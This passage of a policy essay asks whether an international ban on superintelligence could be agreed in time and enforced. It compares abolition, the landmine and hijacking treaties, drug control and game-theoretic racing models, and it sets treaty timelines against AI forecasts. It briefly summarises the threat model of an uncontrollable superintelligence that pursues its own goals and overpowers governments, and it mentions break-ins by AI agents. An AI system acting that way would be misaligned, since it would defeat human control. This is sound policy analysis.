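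Most Britons considered slavery immoral by the mid-eighteenth century but did nothing about it. The people who eventually acted were mainly Dissenters, Protestants such as Quakers, Baptists and Methodists who stood outside or at odds with the Church of England. The law kept Dissenters out of the universities and various public offices and made them pay tithes to the Church. In the West Indies, planters harassed and sometimes killed Dissenting missionaries, while the Church owned two slave plantations on Barbados. Dissenters concluded that slavery abroad and their own treatment at home were parts of one corrupt system.

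They also believed that God punished nations. In a 1783 pamphlet, Quakers asked whether so great an iniquity could go unpunished, and many people took the loss of the American colonies that year as a sign that it would not. This fear makes it harder to separate moral bans from self-protective ones, because an abolitionist who expected God to ruin England over slavery was trying to save England as well as the slaves. Kaufmann and Pape still count the campaign as moral action, which is reasonable because the material losses were real and the campaign's supporters knew about them.

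Religious conviction alone could not win a majority in Parliament. Only about thirty members of the House of Commons, nicknamed the "Saints", were committed to abolition on religious grounds, and the planters and slave merchants had about as many firm supporters. Nearly 400,000 people signed petitions for abolition in 1791–92, but the French Revolution then frightened conservatives away from reform of any kind, and France's own abolition of slavery made the cause look revolutionary. Six more bills failed between 1795 and 1805.

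By 1807 Napoleon had brought slavery back, the victory at Trafalgar had made Britain safer, and a new coalition government supported abolition. Conservatives wanted to appear responsive to the public without extending the vote or giving Catholics political rights. Abolition was the easiest concession because most of its costs fell overseas. Weeks after abolition passed, the government fell over Catholic emancipation.

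Kaufmann and Pape call this bargain a "saintly logroll". In an ordinary logroll, two factions vote for each other's favourite measures. The Saints could not trade votes this way because they would not compromise on slavery and agreed on little else. At first, politicians who backed them gained only the legitimacy of supporting a popular moral cause. Later, they also wanted Dissenters' votes. After the Reform Act of 1832, Dissenters made up about 21 per cent of the electorate, more than the usual gap between the two main parties. Parliament voted to free the colonial slaves the following year, and in 1841 a government fell after proposing to admit cheaper, slave-grown sugar.

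Kaufmann and Pape derive three conditions from this history that make a saintly logroll more likely: the rulers fear losing power, the cause would improve their standing, and the activists can deal with more than one party. They acknowledge that a theory built on one case needs testing on others. But the case counts against the idea that an international consensus must come first. Foreign campaigners had little effect on British policy, and the link with French abolitionists harmed the cause.

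### The argument from self-interest

Advocates of a superintelligence ban usually claim that governments need no such conversion. Andrea Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, gives the argument in a compact form. Miotti runs ControlAI, the group that wrote the British bill. The reasoning has four steps:

1. A superintelligence would pursue its own objectives and could overpower any government's security forces.
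2. Nobody knows how to keep such a system under control, and no technical solution is in sight.
3. An uncontrolled system would therefore threaten its builder as well as the builder's rivals.
4. So no country has an interest in anyone developing one, itself included.

Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, reaches the same conclusion in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026). He contrasts AI with the first atomic test. Physicists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but they calculated beforehand that this was extraordinarily unlikely. Browne argues that AI scientists cannot offer comparable reassurance.

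In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a supplement to their 2025 book on superintelligence, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that governments take risks but do not seek their own destruction. North Korea, for example, built nuclear weapons in defiance of international law but has not used them. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a state might build superintelligence if it believed that doing so had a 95 per cent chance of bringing it great wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. They think those odds are badly wrong, and that a coalition of major powers could deter any leader who believed them.

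*The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay by philosophers at the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven in Belgium, makes a weaker claim that is easier to defend, and explicitly makes no moral appeal. A missile harms its target, but losing control of a superintelligence would harm its developer too, so a selfish state could prefer a moratorium if it thought the potential loss was large enough. The essay concedes that current investment suggests the major powers still expect the benefits of racing to outweigh the downsides.

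That concession shows the gap in Miotti's argument. His fourth step follows easily if loss of control is nearly certain, but if it is only possible, building superintelligence is a gamble, which states are sometimes willing to take.

### When building pays

Suppose that a state can build superintelligence first and that nobody else will build it if this state abstains. Keeping control brings a gain, *V*. Catastrophe has probability *p* and costs *L*. With abstention set at zero, building pays when

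(1 − *p*)*V* > *pL*

Rearranging gives a tipping point at *p* = *V*/(*V* + *L*). If *V* is 10 and *L* is 1,000, the tipping point is 10/1,010, or about 1 per cent. Only the ratio of *V* to *L* matters, so the units are arbitrary. The table keeps *V* at 10 and varies the rest.

| The state's view | *p* | *L* | Expected value of building |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The danger is remote | 0.1% | 1,000 | +9.0 |
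| The danger is real | 5% | 1,000 | −40.5 |
| The danger is real, but most of the loss falls on others | 5% | 100 | +4.5 |
| Catastrophe is nearly certain | 95% | 100 | −94.5 |

Yudkowsky and Soares's reckless state would thus make a bad bet unless it valued the loss at less than 19 times the gain. It might value the loss that low if it counted only its own citizens or ignored future generations. A ruler who expected to lose power or a war might value it even lower, having little left to lose. But such selfishness makes almost no difference when catastrophe is nearly certain, so the claim that no state has an interest in building superintelligence is strongest in that case. The claim becomes much weaker as estimates of *p* fall.

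The gain is uncertain too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) criticises Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who urged the United States to build superintelligence first. It warns that China might start a preventive war before the Americans finished, and that an American monopoly could empower dictators at home. If such dangers cut *V* from 10 to 2, the tipping point drops to 0.2 per cent. But a leader who hoped to become the dictator would count that outcome as a gain.

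Sceptics dispute *p* itself. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, considers the extinction threat speculative. He has argued that language models lack the understanding of the physical world and the ability to plan that human-level intelligence requires. He has also argued that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers will make AI safe step by step, as they did with jet engines. His argument about planning looks weaker now that AI agents carry out long tasks on their own, but whether intelligence brings a desire to dominate is still an open question.

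At the values used above, building is justified only if *p* is below 1 per cent, so it is not enough to call the danger unproven. But nobody has measured *p* or *L*, and with a large enough assumed loss, the same formula would rule out almost any technology on the slightest suspicion. Surveys of researchers do not settle the matter, since they record opinions about an event that has no precedent, but they do show that worry is common. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), the study behind the Leuven essay, cites results from more than 2,700 researchers, of whom between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome.

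### A rival that builds anyway

The comparison so far has assumed that if this state does not build superintelligence, nobody will. Now suppose that a rival certainly will, with the same chance of catastrophe. The expected loss, *pL*, is then the same whether or not this state builds, so only the advantage of building first affects its choice. Even a state that put *p* at 50 per cent would prefer to build first. Each state may therefore have a reason to race, even though all of them may be better off if nobody builds.

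Roussel and colleagues model this problem as a choice between racing and pausing for each of two states. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* measures the winner's advantage. Both states lose *C* in a catastrophe. A racing state that wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control, a figure they base on the surveys, while a pausing state that wins keeps control.

Take two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest (*W* = 1), with little uncertainty about the technology. If one races while the other pauses, the racer's chance of winning rises from 50 to about 82 per cent. The model's formulas then give two thresholds:

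- If the rival is pausing, pausing pays when *C* is at least 1.6 times the value of a safe win.
- If the rival is racing, pausing pays only when *C* is at least 8.9 times that value.

The second threshold is much higher because a state that pauses alone lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 15 to about 12 per cent, while its own chance of winning falls to 18 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls so little because the state still racing will probably win anyway.

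When *C* is below 1.6, both states race, although both would do better if neither did. This is the prisoner's dilemma that critics of a moratorium have in mind. When *C* is between 1.6 and 8.9, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, and the result depends on whether each state trusts the other to hold back. Above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does. If one state is far ahead in capability, it may pause while the other races to catch up.

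The model is more favourable to a ban than it first appears, because a state that "pauses" can still win, as if it were developing superintelligence slowly and with perfect safety. If pausing meant stopping completely, a state that paused alone would give up any chance of winning and still face the 15 per cent risk from its rival. Racing would then be the better response to a racing rival, however large *C* was. A mutual ban could still be stable, but only with trust or effective verification.

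Both states also have the same *C* in the model, and Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs to future work. This is a serious omission for a treaty between the United States and China. If one government puts *p* at 5 per cent and the other at 0.1 per cent, with *V* at 10 and *L* at 1,000, the worried government wants a ban, while the confident one expects to gain about 9 from building. To change the confident government's mind, the worried one must supply convincing evidence, or a payment or threat worth more than 9, which is nearly the whole prize. A confident state that gave in would be complying under pressure, much as Brazil did in 1850, and would not see the ban as self-protection.

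Beliefs can converge, and Roussel and colleagues think people are coming to see losing control of AI as more harmful. They cite opinion polls, the first AI safety summit in 2023 and President Biden's executive order on AI that year. But President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so official concern can also fall.

### Moral and religious arguments

A moral objection could in principle restrain a state that expected to win safely. Some religious leaders have offered one. In Rome in October 2025, Christian and Jewish leaders, including the president of the US National Association of Evangelicals, signed a declaration calling for a "collective moral red line" against developing superintelligence until people agree that it is safe, controllable and wanted by the public (the text is in Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders*). In *How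 the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence*, Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan who advises the Vatican on AI, argues that AI must remain a tool and never become a master. He considers it morally unacceptable to build uncontrollable systems or hand critical decisions to them, and wants binding treaties.

Benanti and the Rome signatories would both allow superintelligence once scientists and the public were satisfied, whereas abolitionists would not have accepted a slave trade that experts had certified as safe. Only their demand for public consent goes beyond self-protection. A government might judge a 0.5 per cent risk worth taking for its own country, but people elsewhere would bear that risk without having agreed to it. This objection concerns how the builder treats other people, and it holds even when the builder calculates that building is worth the risk.

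Other religious statements are broader or milder. In his first encyclical, in May 2026, Pope Leo XIV urged governments and technology leaders to "disarm" AI. His concerns included inequality, weakened relationships and concentrated power (Catholic News Service, *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*). In September, two Catholic specialists told Gina Christian that AI leaders' calls for a slowdown deserved attention (*Experts*, 2026).

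Public disapproval of developing superintelligence is already widespread. In a US poll reported in Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* (2025), 64 per cent said that nobody should develop it until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. British disapproval of slavery was also widespread for decades before anyone organised it. The nearest counterpart to the Dissenters' network is still small. The Alliance for Secure AI's *Faith Leaders for Secure AI* invites pastors to join a coalition because they speak every week to communities that lawmakers rarely reach. The coalition has not yet shown that their congregations would change their votes over AI, as many Methodists did over slavery in the early 1830s.

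Opponents of superintelligence do meet one of Kaufmann and Pape's conditions, since they can deal with more than one party. Miotti notes that supporters of the 2025 call for a prohibition included Susan Rice, a national security adviser to President Obama, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. But abolition appealed to British conservatives partly because it left economic power at home largely undisturbed, whereas an American government that banned superintelligence would confront some of the country's richest companies.

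## How long prohibitions take to form, compared with forecasts of AI progress

Even governments that want the same ban usually need years to agree on a text and ratify it. That delay matters more for a ban on superintelligence than it did for most earlier prohibitions. A late treaty against the slave trade could still stop later voyages, but if MIRI is right about the danger, a treaty that took effect after the first superintelligence was built would be useless.

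### Formation times of seven prohibitions

The table below lists the first organised campaign against each activity, then the dates when states signed the first multilateral treaty against it and when that treaty took effect. It leaves out regional treaties and bilateral ones, such as Britain's with Spain in 1817.

The hijacking dates come from *Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Seizure of Aircraft*, a Commonwealth commentary on the treaty, and from Our World in Data's *Airline hijackings were once common but are very rare today*. The date of the landmine campaign comes from *International Campaign to Ban Landmines*, on the Nobel Prize website. The date the landmine treaty was signed comes from Human Rights Watch (2011), and the date it entered into force comes from Rutherford (1999), *The Hague and Ottawa Conventions*. The cluster munitions treaty dates come from the United Nations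 Audiovisual Library of International Law's *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2012). The other dates are standard.

| Prohibition | Campaign begins | Treaty signed | In force | Campaign to force | Activity nearly gone |
|---|---|---|---|---:|---|
| Slave trade | 1787, London committee | 1841, five European powers | 1842 | 55 years | 1860s, in the Atlantic |
| Drugs | 1874, British anti-opium society | 1912, Hague | 1915, a few states | 41 years | No |
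| Spread of nuclear weapons | 1945, American atomic scientists | 1968, Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1970 | 24 years | No; four more states have built bombs |
| Aircraft hijacking | Sept 1968, UN aviation agency | Dec 1970, Hague | Oct 1971 | 3 years | After 2001 |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | 1974, American environmentalists | 1987, Montreal | 1989 | 14 years | About 2010, for the main group (CFCs) |
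| Anti-personnel mines | Oct 1992, six organisations | Dec 1997, Ottawa | March 1999 | 6 years | No |
| Cluster munitions | Nov 2003, Cluster Munition Coalition | Dec 2008, Oslo | Aug 2010 | 7 years | No |

The starting dates are partly a matter of judgment. Hijacking never had a campaign like the others, so its row begins when the assembly of the International Civil Aviation Organization asked for a study. But the United States and Venezuela had proposed rules on hijacking in 1962, and counting from then would give nine years instead of three. The Red Cross was already worried about landmines in the 1950s. The table is precise enough to separate prohibitions that took years from those that took decades, but not for much finer comparisons.

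### What made some prohibitions fast

A sudden rise in harm helped most in the case of hijacking. The Commonwealth commentary counts 67 hijackings between 1930 and 1967, then 35 in 1968 and 87 in 1969. In September 1970 Palestinian militants seized several airliners and blew up three of them on a Jordanian airstrip while the world's press watched. The treaty conference met that December. The convention required each member to make hijacking a serious crime, and to extradite a suspected hijacker or submit the case to its own prosecutors. These duties were a small burden for most governments. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted the treaty, so including them did not delay it.

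Action to protect the ozone layer was slower at first. Scientists proposed in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, were destroying the layer, and producers disputed this for a decade. In May 1985 British researchers reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and 28 months later governments signed the Montreal Protocol. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs. The largest, DuPont, supported international limits in 1986, when it could expect to sell the replacements.

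The slave trade and drugs had none of these advantages. There were many sellers, profits were large, and several governments drew revenue from the business. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was delayed instead because the two superpowers disagreed for years about what it should allow within their alliances. Once they presented identical drafts in August 1967, the treaty was ready for signature within ten months.

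Like ozone-depleting chemicals, frontier AI has few leading producers. Unlike those chemicals, superintelligence has no obvious substitute, since developers want it for abilities that existing systems lack.

### The Ottawa and Oslo processes

States concluded the landmine and cluster munitions treaties despite great-power disagreement by proceeding without some of the great powers. Both efforts followed failed talks on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where any participant could block a decision.

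Those talks ended in May 1996 with new restrictions on landmines but no ban. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, launched a separate negotiation that October, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Ottawa Treaty*. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Adoption of the Convention* lists ten states in the core group behind it, including Austria, Norway and South Africa. In December the UN General Assembly voted 155 to none, with ten abstentions, to call for a ban, and two months later Austria convened experts to work on a text. Williams (1999), the campaign's coordinator, recalls in *The International Campaign to Ban Landmines* that most governments and militaries thought the idea utopian when the campaign began. Governments signed the treaty fourteen months after Axworthy's announcement.

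Rutherford, a political scientist, attributes much of the speed to the voting rule. At the final drafting conference a majority could decide, and although the delegates never actually voted, anyone who wanted to weaken the text knew that it would take many allies. The United States arrived with five linked demands:

- an exception for mines in Korea
- a delay before the treaty took effect
- a changed definition of an anti-personnel mine
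- stronger verification
- a right to withdraw in a national emergency

The United States, Russia and China stayed out of the mine treaty. Rutherford calls its entry into force the fastest of any major treaty. The hijacking convention was quicker, entering into force ten months after signature compared with fifteen for the mine treaty, but it needed only ten ratifications, while the mine treaty needed forty.

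Norway's process on cluster munitions went further by restricting who could take part. The core group wrote the draft and took it to conferences in Lima, Vienna and Wellington. Attendance rose from 67 states in Lima to 138 in Vienna. In Wellington, 82 states endorsed a declaration committing them to negotiate a ban. Only governments that had endorsed it could join the final talks in Dublin as full participants, though others could observe. The process took fifteen months, from the Oslo declaration in February 2007 to the agreed text in May 2008.

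This method would not work for superintelligence, because a ban has to bind the United States and China. The landmine treaty removed mines from the armies that joined, even though the United States did not. A superintelligence treaty without the United States and China would leave most frontier training untouched. It might create some stigma, and it could do more if its members controlled something both countries needed, such as chipmaking equipment.

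Verification is another obstacle. The mine treaty's sponsors kept inspections to a minimum, partly to attract more signatures. Rutherford points out that states could accept this because a secret stock of mines would not threaten anyone's survival, whereas a hidden nuclear or biological weapon might. A hidden superintelligence project might threaten survival too. Rutherford's comparison also includes the 1899 Hague conference, where delegates took about ten weeks to produce declarations against expanding bullets, bombs dropped from balloons and poison gas. The declarations had no verification, and armies were using gas on a large scale by 1915.

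### What the AI forecasts predict

Forecasters often mean different things by similar words, and few of the best-known forecasts are about superintelligence itself. The most closely watched trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI agent's 50 per cent time horizon as the time a human expert takes to do tasks that the agent is predicted to complete half the time. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on the newer, harder tasks with checkable answers.

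The growth trend in METR's time horizons seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Another limitation is that the tasks mostly involve software. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

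Two founders of DeepMind have forecast when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. On 25 November, Shane Legg put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50 per cent, and gave 65 per cent as a provisional figure. He defines minimal AGI as an AI that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Demis Hassabis uses a stricter definition, an AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and expects it in two to three years, in 2028 or 2029 (Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). Earlier in the year, he had said three to five years.

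The survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers behind the racing model in the previous section gives a much later date. In 2023, respondents put a 50 per cent chance on machines outperforming humans at every task, and more cheaply, by 2047. That milestone is closer to superintelligence than Legg's is. But the answers are three years old, and the same survey a year earlier had given 2060. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with progress over the past 18 months and found that superforecasters and AI experts had both expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders promised in six months arrived in six to 18. If their longer forecasts were late in the same proportion, which is a guess, Hassabis's AGI would arrive between 2028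 and 2035.

The least certain part of these forecasts is how soon superintelligence would follow AGI. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the claim that AI will soon automate AI research from the claim that progress will then accelerate to superintelligence. The second claim depends on a feedback loop in which better AI supplies more research labour, which in turn produces better AI. The loop could weaken if researchers ran short of computing power for experiments. Davidson became much more confident of the first claim this autumn, but only moderately more confident of the second.

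METR's study of Anthropic changed Davidson's mind. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the study as finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that research done by AI probably explained most of the speedup. Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

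The date of AGI matters almost as much for the MIRI draft as the date of superintelligence, because Scher and colleagues want the halt to begin before an AGI can automate AI research. They expect events after that point to move too fast for a treaty.

### Treaty time in doublings

If a quantity doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2<sup>*t*/*d*</sup> in *t* months. For the Oslo process, 15 months with a doubling time of 3.6 months gives 4.2 doublings, an 18-fold rise. The table also uses a doubling time of seven months, which METR (2026) gives for its original measurements over 2019 to 2025.

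| Period | Comparable negotiation | Growth at 3.6 months | Growth at 7 months |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 15 months | Cluster munitions, Oslo declaration to agreed text | 18-fold (4.2 doublings) | 4.4-fold (2.1) |
| 27 months | Hijacking, first request to signature | 181-fold (7.5) | 14-fold (3.9) |
| 5 years | Landmines, start of campaign to signature, roughly | 104,000-fold (16.7) | 380-fold (8.6) |

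This calculation extrapolates a trend and is not a forecast. An 18-fold rise from 27 hours would give a task of about 490 hours, or twelve working weeks, which is easy to imagine. The five-year figure would give a task of about 1,400 working years, which no person could do and METR could not time. The results of the two growth rates also differ by a factor of more than 250 after five years. The calculation shows only that a negotiation that diplomats consider very fast is long by the standards of current AI development. Negotiators could start by discussing one generation of AI systems and sign after several newer generations had replaced it.

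Suppose the campaign for a superintelligence ban began with the public statement of October 2025. At the pace of the landmine campaign, states would sign a treaty in December 2030 and it would take effect in March 2032, after both DeepMind founders expect AGI. At the pace of the hijacking convention, they would sign in January 2028 and the treaty would take effect that November. At the pace of the ozone treaty, it would take effect at the end of 2039, after Hassabis expects AGI but well before the 2047 forecast. Whether a ban could take effect in time therefore depends heavily on which forecast is right, though under the shorter forecasts only the hijacking convention's pace comes close to being fast enough.

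### Agreement in stages

One reply is that governments need not wait for a finished treaty. Scher and colleagues sketch a sequence of six stages, which they describe as a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation:

1. The American and Chinese leaders make a joint declaration, including a promise not to be first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Both countries start tracking chips and researching verification.
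2. They open secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems, and give notice of major training runs.
3. They negotiate the limits on training, chips and research, and test the methods for checking compliance.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Governments direct resources to the problems that make superintelligence unsafe.
6. Developers build it, using the solutions.

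The ozone agreements are a precedent for this approach. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed governments to research and further talks but set no limits on any chemical. The Montreal Protocol added limits two years later, and the parties then tightened them repeatedly.

The sequence's weakness is that its first three stages would not slow AI down. It has no timetable, but if each of those stages took six months, METR's measure would double five times, a 32-fold rise, before the limits applied. Scher and colleagues themselves warn that delay makes a ban harder to enforce, because chips spread and more suppliers appear. The early stages would still be useful if they made the later ones quicker. Inspectors who already had a tested method and a list of data centres could start work soon after a political decision.

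### A pause before the treaty

Governments could also stop first and negotiate afterwards, as they did with nuclear tests. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 without a treaty, and the pause lasted nearly three years. Negotiators did not settle their dispute over inspections in that time, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. The treaty of 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space but left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

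How much time a pause in frontier training would provide depends on who joined it. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that the United States could pause alone for about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. That is well under half the length of the Oslo talks. A pause by both countries might last a couple of years before a developer elsewhere reached the frontier. That would be long enough for a negotiation at the pace of the hijacking convention, provided that each country could tell whether the other had stopped.

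### An emergency agreement

Governments can act much faster after a disaster. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and by 27 October a convention on notifying other countries of nuclear accidents was in force, with both superpowers among its signatories. That convention prohibited nothing, so a closer precedent for a ban is Resolution 1373, which the UN Security Council adopted 17 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It required every state to make financing terrorism a crime, with no need for ratification. The Council acted quickly partly because it borrowed from a 1999 treaty that few states had yet ratified. It could pass a similar resolution on AI if none of its five permanent members, which include the United States and China, used its veto.

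Such a plan relies on an incident that is bad enough to change minds in Washington and Beijing but leaves governments able to respond. The break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 led to joint statements and calls for testing, but no binding agreement. Hassabis has reportedly warned of a serious security incident within about two years unless standards rise, but he also argues, according to Kanchwala, that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation." Rules written in two weeks would risk being wrong. Scher and colleagues propose doing the slow work before an incident: locating the chips, building the verification equipment, setting up hotlines between American and Chinese officials, and rehearsing the response. Governments could do most of this without first agreeing that superintelligence should be banned.

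## What makes a banned activity possible to suppress

A treaty against superintelligence that took effect in time would still have to stop people from building superintelligence. Drug control is the best-known example of a nearly universal ban that has not ended the activity it forbids. The system is more than a century old, and 191 parties have joined the 1988 convention against drug trafficking, but the trade still supplies hundreds of millions of people.

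### A ban that lasts without ending the trade

The Single Convention of 1961 gave countries where non-medical opium use was traditional 15 years to end it, and gave countries where coca chewing or non-medical cannabis use was traditional 25 years. Those deadlines passed in 1979 and 1989. In 1998 governments promised to significantly reduce the drug problem within about a decade. Ekici (2016), in *Why Does The International Drug-Control System Fail?*, reports that the number of drug users grew by 37 per cent between 1998 and 2013, while the world's population grew by about 20 per cent. Ekici, who represented Turkey at many UN drug meetings, recalls delegates returning each year to find no significant improvement.

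Few governments left the drug control system because of this record. Smith, in *Book Review*, quotes Peter Andreas and Ethan Nadelmann as saying that a prohibition regime's failure "does not necessarily signal its future demise". They thought the drug ban would keep its "symbolic allure" as a way of expressing moral disapproval, and that governments were unlikely to defect openly. Powerful states also protect the ban. Buxton, in *The Historical Foundations of the Narcotic Drug Control Regime*, notes that several of them, including the United States, did not support pressure to revise its founding ideas.

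A ban can reduce a trade without coming close to ending it. *Confronting unintended consequences* (2009), from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), argues that illegality keeps cocaine and heroin scarce and expensive, so traffickers concentrate on rich countries. Cocaine cost about $9 a gram in Bolivia in 2005, a tenth of the American price, but average income was 42 times higher in the United States. Relative to income, cocaine was therefore about four times as expensive in Bolivia, even though Bolivia produced it.

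UNODC has an institutional interest in defending drug control, but evidence from legalisation also suggests that prohibition reduces drug use. *On Reuter’s contribution to the drug policy debate* (Aziani, 2026) reviews research by economist Peter Reuter and his colleagues, who found that legal, for-profit sale of cannabis in the United States substantially raised production and potency, lowered prices and increased consumption among older users. Drug prohibition has probably made drug use less common than it would otherwise be, without making it rare.

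### Conditions that help or hinder enforcement

Nadelmann attributed such differences in success partly to how vulnerable each activity is to enforcement. That vulnerability has several components:

- how much equipment, money and skill the activity requires
- how easily people can conceal it
- whether those who know about it have a reason to report it
- how strongly buyers want it
- whether something lawful would satisfy them instead

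The table compares four activities on these points.

| Condition | Pirate vessels | Slave ships | Drug crops | Counterfeit currency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resources and skill | Armed ship, crew, friendly port | Ocean-going ship, large capital, agents on two coasts | Land, seed, simple processing | Good printing and paper |
| Concealment | Easy at sea, hard in port | Hard with captives aboard, easier under a protected flag | Fields easy to see, finished drugs easy to hide | Press easy to hide, but notes must circulate |
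| Reporting | Owners and insurers complain | Captives cannot, buyers will not | Growers, dealers and users stay silent | Shops and banks check notes |
| Demand | For cheap goods, whatever their origin | Strong in Brazil and Cuba | Strong and persistent | Almost none from people who know |
| Lawful substitute | The same goods | Free or indentured labour, at higher cost | Partial | Genuine money |
| Outcome | Rare in the Atlantic by the late 1720s | Trade ended in the 1860s | Never rare | Rare beside genuine notes |

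An Atlantic pirate captain could hide at sea, but he had to come ashore to clean his hull and sell his plunder. His customers wanted goods such as sugar or cloth, which they could also buy lawfully. Once colonial governors stopped tolerating pirates in their ports, the navy could suppress them much more easily. A pirate's victims also wanted him caught, so the authorities heard about his crimes far more readily than they hear about heroin sales.

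A forger's press fits in a cellar, where police may never find it. But forged notes are worthless until somebody accepts them, and shopkeepers check notes because they usually bear the loss on a fake. In 2024 the European Central Bank counted about 18 counterfeits for every million genuine euro notes in circulation.

New technology can change these conditions. In the 1990s, cheap colour copiers and scanners let untrained people make passable counterfeit banknotes. Central banks added features that were harder to copy and persuaded makers of copiers and image software to include code that detects banknotes and blocks copying. They could do this because fairly few companies made the equipment.

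Slave ships and poppy fields are much harder to hide than a press, yet the slave and opium trades both survived decades of enforcement. Detecting an activity is of limited use if the authorities aren't allowed to intervene or its organisers can quickly start again elsewhere.

### The slave trade under naval patrol

After Parliament banned the British slave trade in 1807, the navy began patrolling about 2,000 miles of the West African coast. According to Wills's *The Royal Navy and the suppression of the Atlantic slave trade* (2012), the patrol squadron had six ships in 1818, stayed below ten throughout the 1820s and reached 27 by 1848. The Admiralty usually sent its smallest warships. It also used captured slave ships, including the *Black Joke*, because they were fast enough to catch others.

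Slave traders needed ships, agents in both Africa and the Americas, and supplies for hundreds of captives, so the trade was expensive and could be disrupted at many points. But British captains had no general right to search foreign ships in peacetime, so Britain had to negotiate permission from one government after another. Traders responded by changing flags, and the American flag was especially useful because the United States did not agree to a mutual right of search until 1862.

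Even a ship whose government had signed a treaty could often escape. Until 1830, Portuguese and Brazilian traders could lawfully carry captives from Africa south of the equator, including Angola, one of the main sources of slaves for Brazil. Until the late 1830s, courts could generally condemn a ship only if it had captives aboard when the navy caught it. A captain could wait off the coast with shackles and food ready, then take captives aboard and leave when the patrol was out of sight. Some crews threw captives overboard during a chase to destroy the evidence.

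Britain closed much of this second loophole through a treaty with Spain in 1835 and an act of Parliament in 1839. Equipment such as shackles, or far more water casks than an ordinary crew could need, was now enough for a conviction. The superintelligence bills restrict precursors as well as the finished system for a similar reason.

The navy also attacked the trade on land. In 1849, at Gallinas in what is now Sierra Leone, it moved against the barracoons, the pens where traders held captives before shipping them. Two years later it captured Lagos, which Sullivan, in *Britain's War Against the Slave Trade*, calls the last slaving hotspot on the west coast.

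For most of this period the results were poor. Kaufmann and Pape estimate that an average of 525,000 people per decade were shipped across the Atlantic from 1811 to 1850. In the 1790s, when the trade was slightly below its 1780s peak, European colonies, the United States and Brazil had imported 771,000. British ships had carried just over half the trade before abolition, so the number per decade should have roughly halved if nobody had taken over their business. It fell by only about a third.

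In *The long campaign*, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan used new archival data to measure what Britain's anti-slavery patrols achieved. The patrols captured some 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people. At the peak, in the late 1840s and early 1850s, more than 14 per cent of the Royal Navy was on anti-slavery duty. Gwee and Tan nevertheless found that the patrols had at best a modest effect on the size of the slave trade.

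Wills puts the number of people freed higher, at nearly 200,000, but that is only 6.2 per cent of the 3.2 million who left West Africa as slaves between 1808 and 1863. These percentages leave out part of the patrols' effect. Gwee and Tan's totals imply fewer than 100 people freed per captured ship, while a loaded slaver often carried several hundred. Many captured ships must therefore have been empty, and seizing an empty ship could prevent a voyage without adding to the number freed. The risk of capture also raised the price of slaves in the Americas, but planters in Brazil and Cuba paid the higher price and could still make money.

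### How Brazil's market closed

Brazil banned slave imports in 1831, partly to satisfy its treaty with Britain, but officials rarely enforced the law, which Brazilians came to describe as "for the English to see". By the middle of the century, nearly 80 per cent of transatlantic slave voyages sailed under Brazilian or Portuguese flags, so what Brazil did about imports mattered more than what most other countries did.

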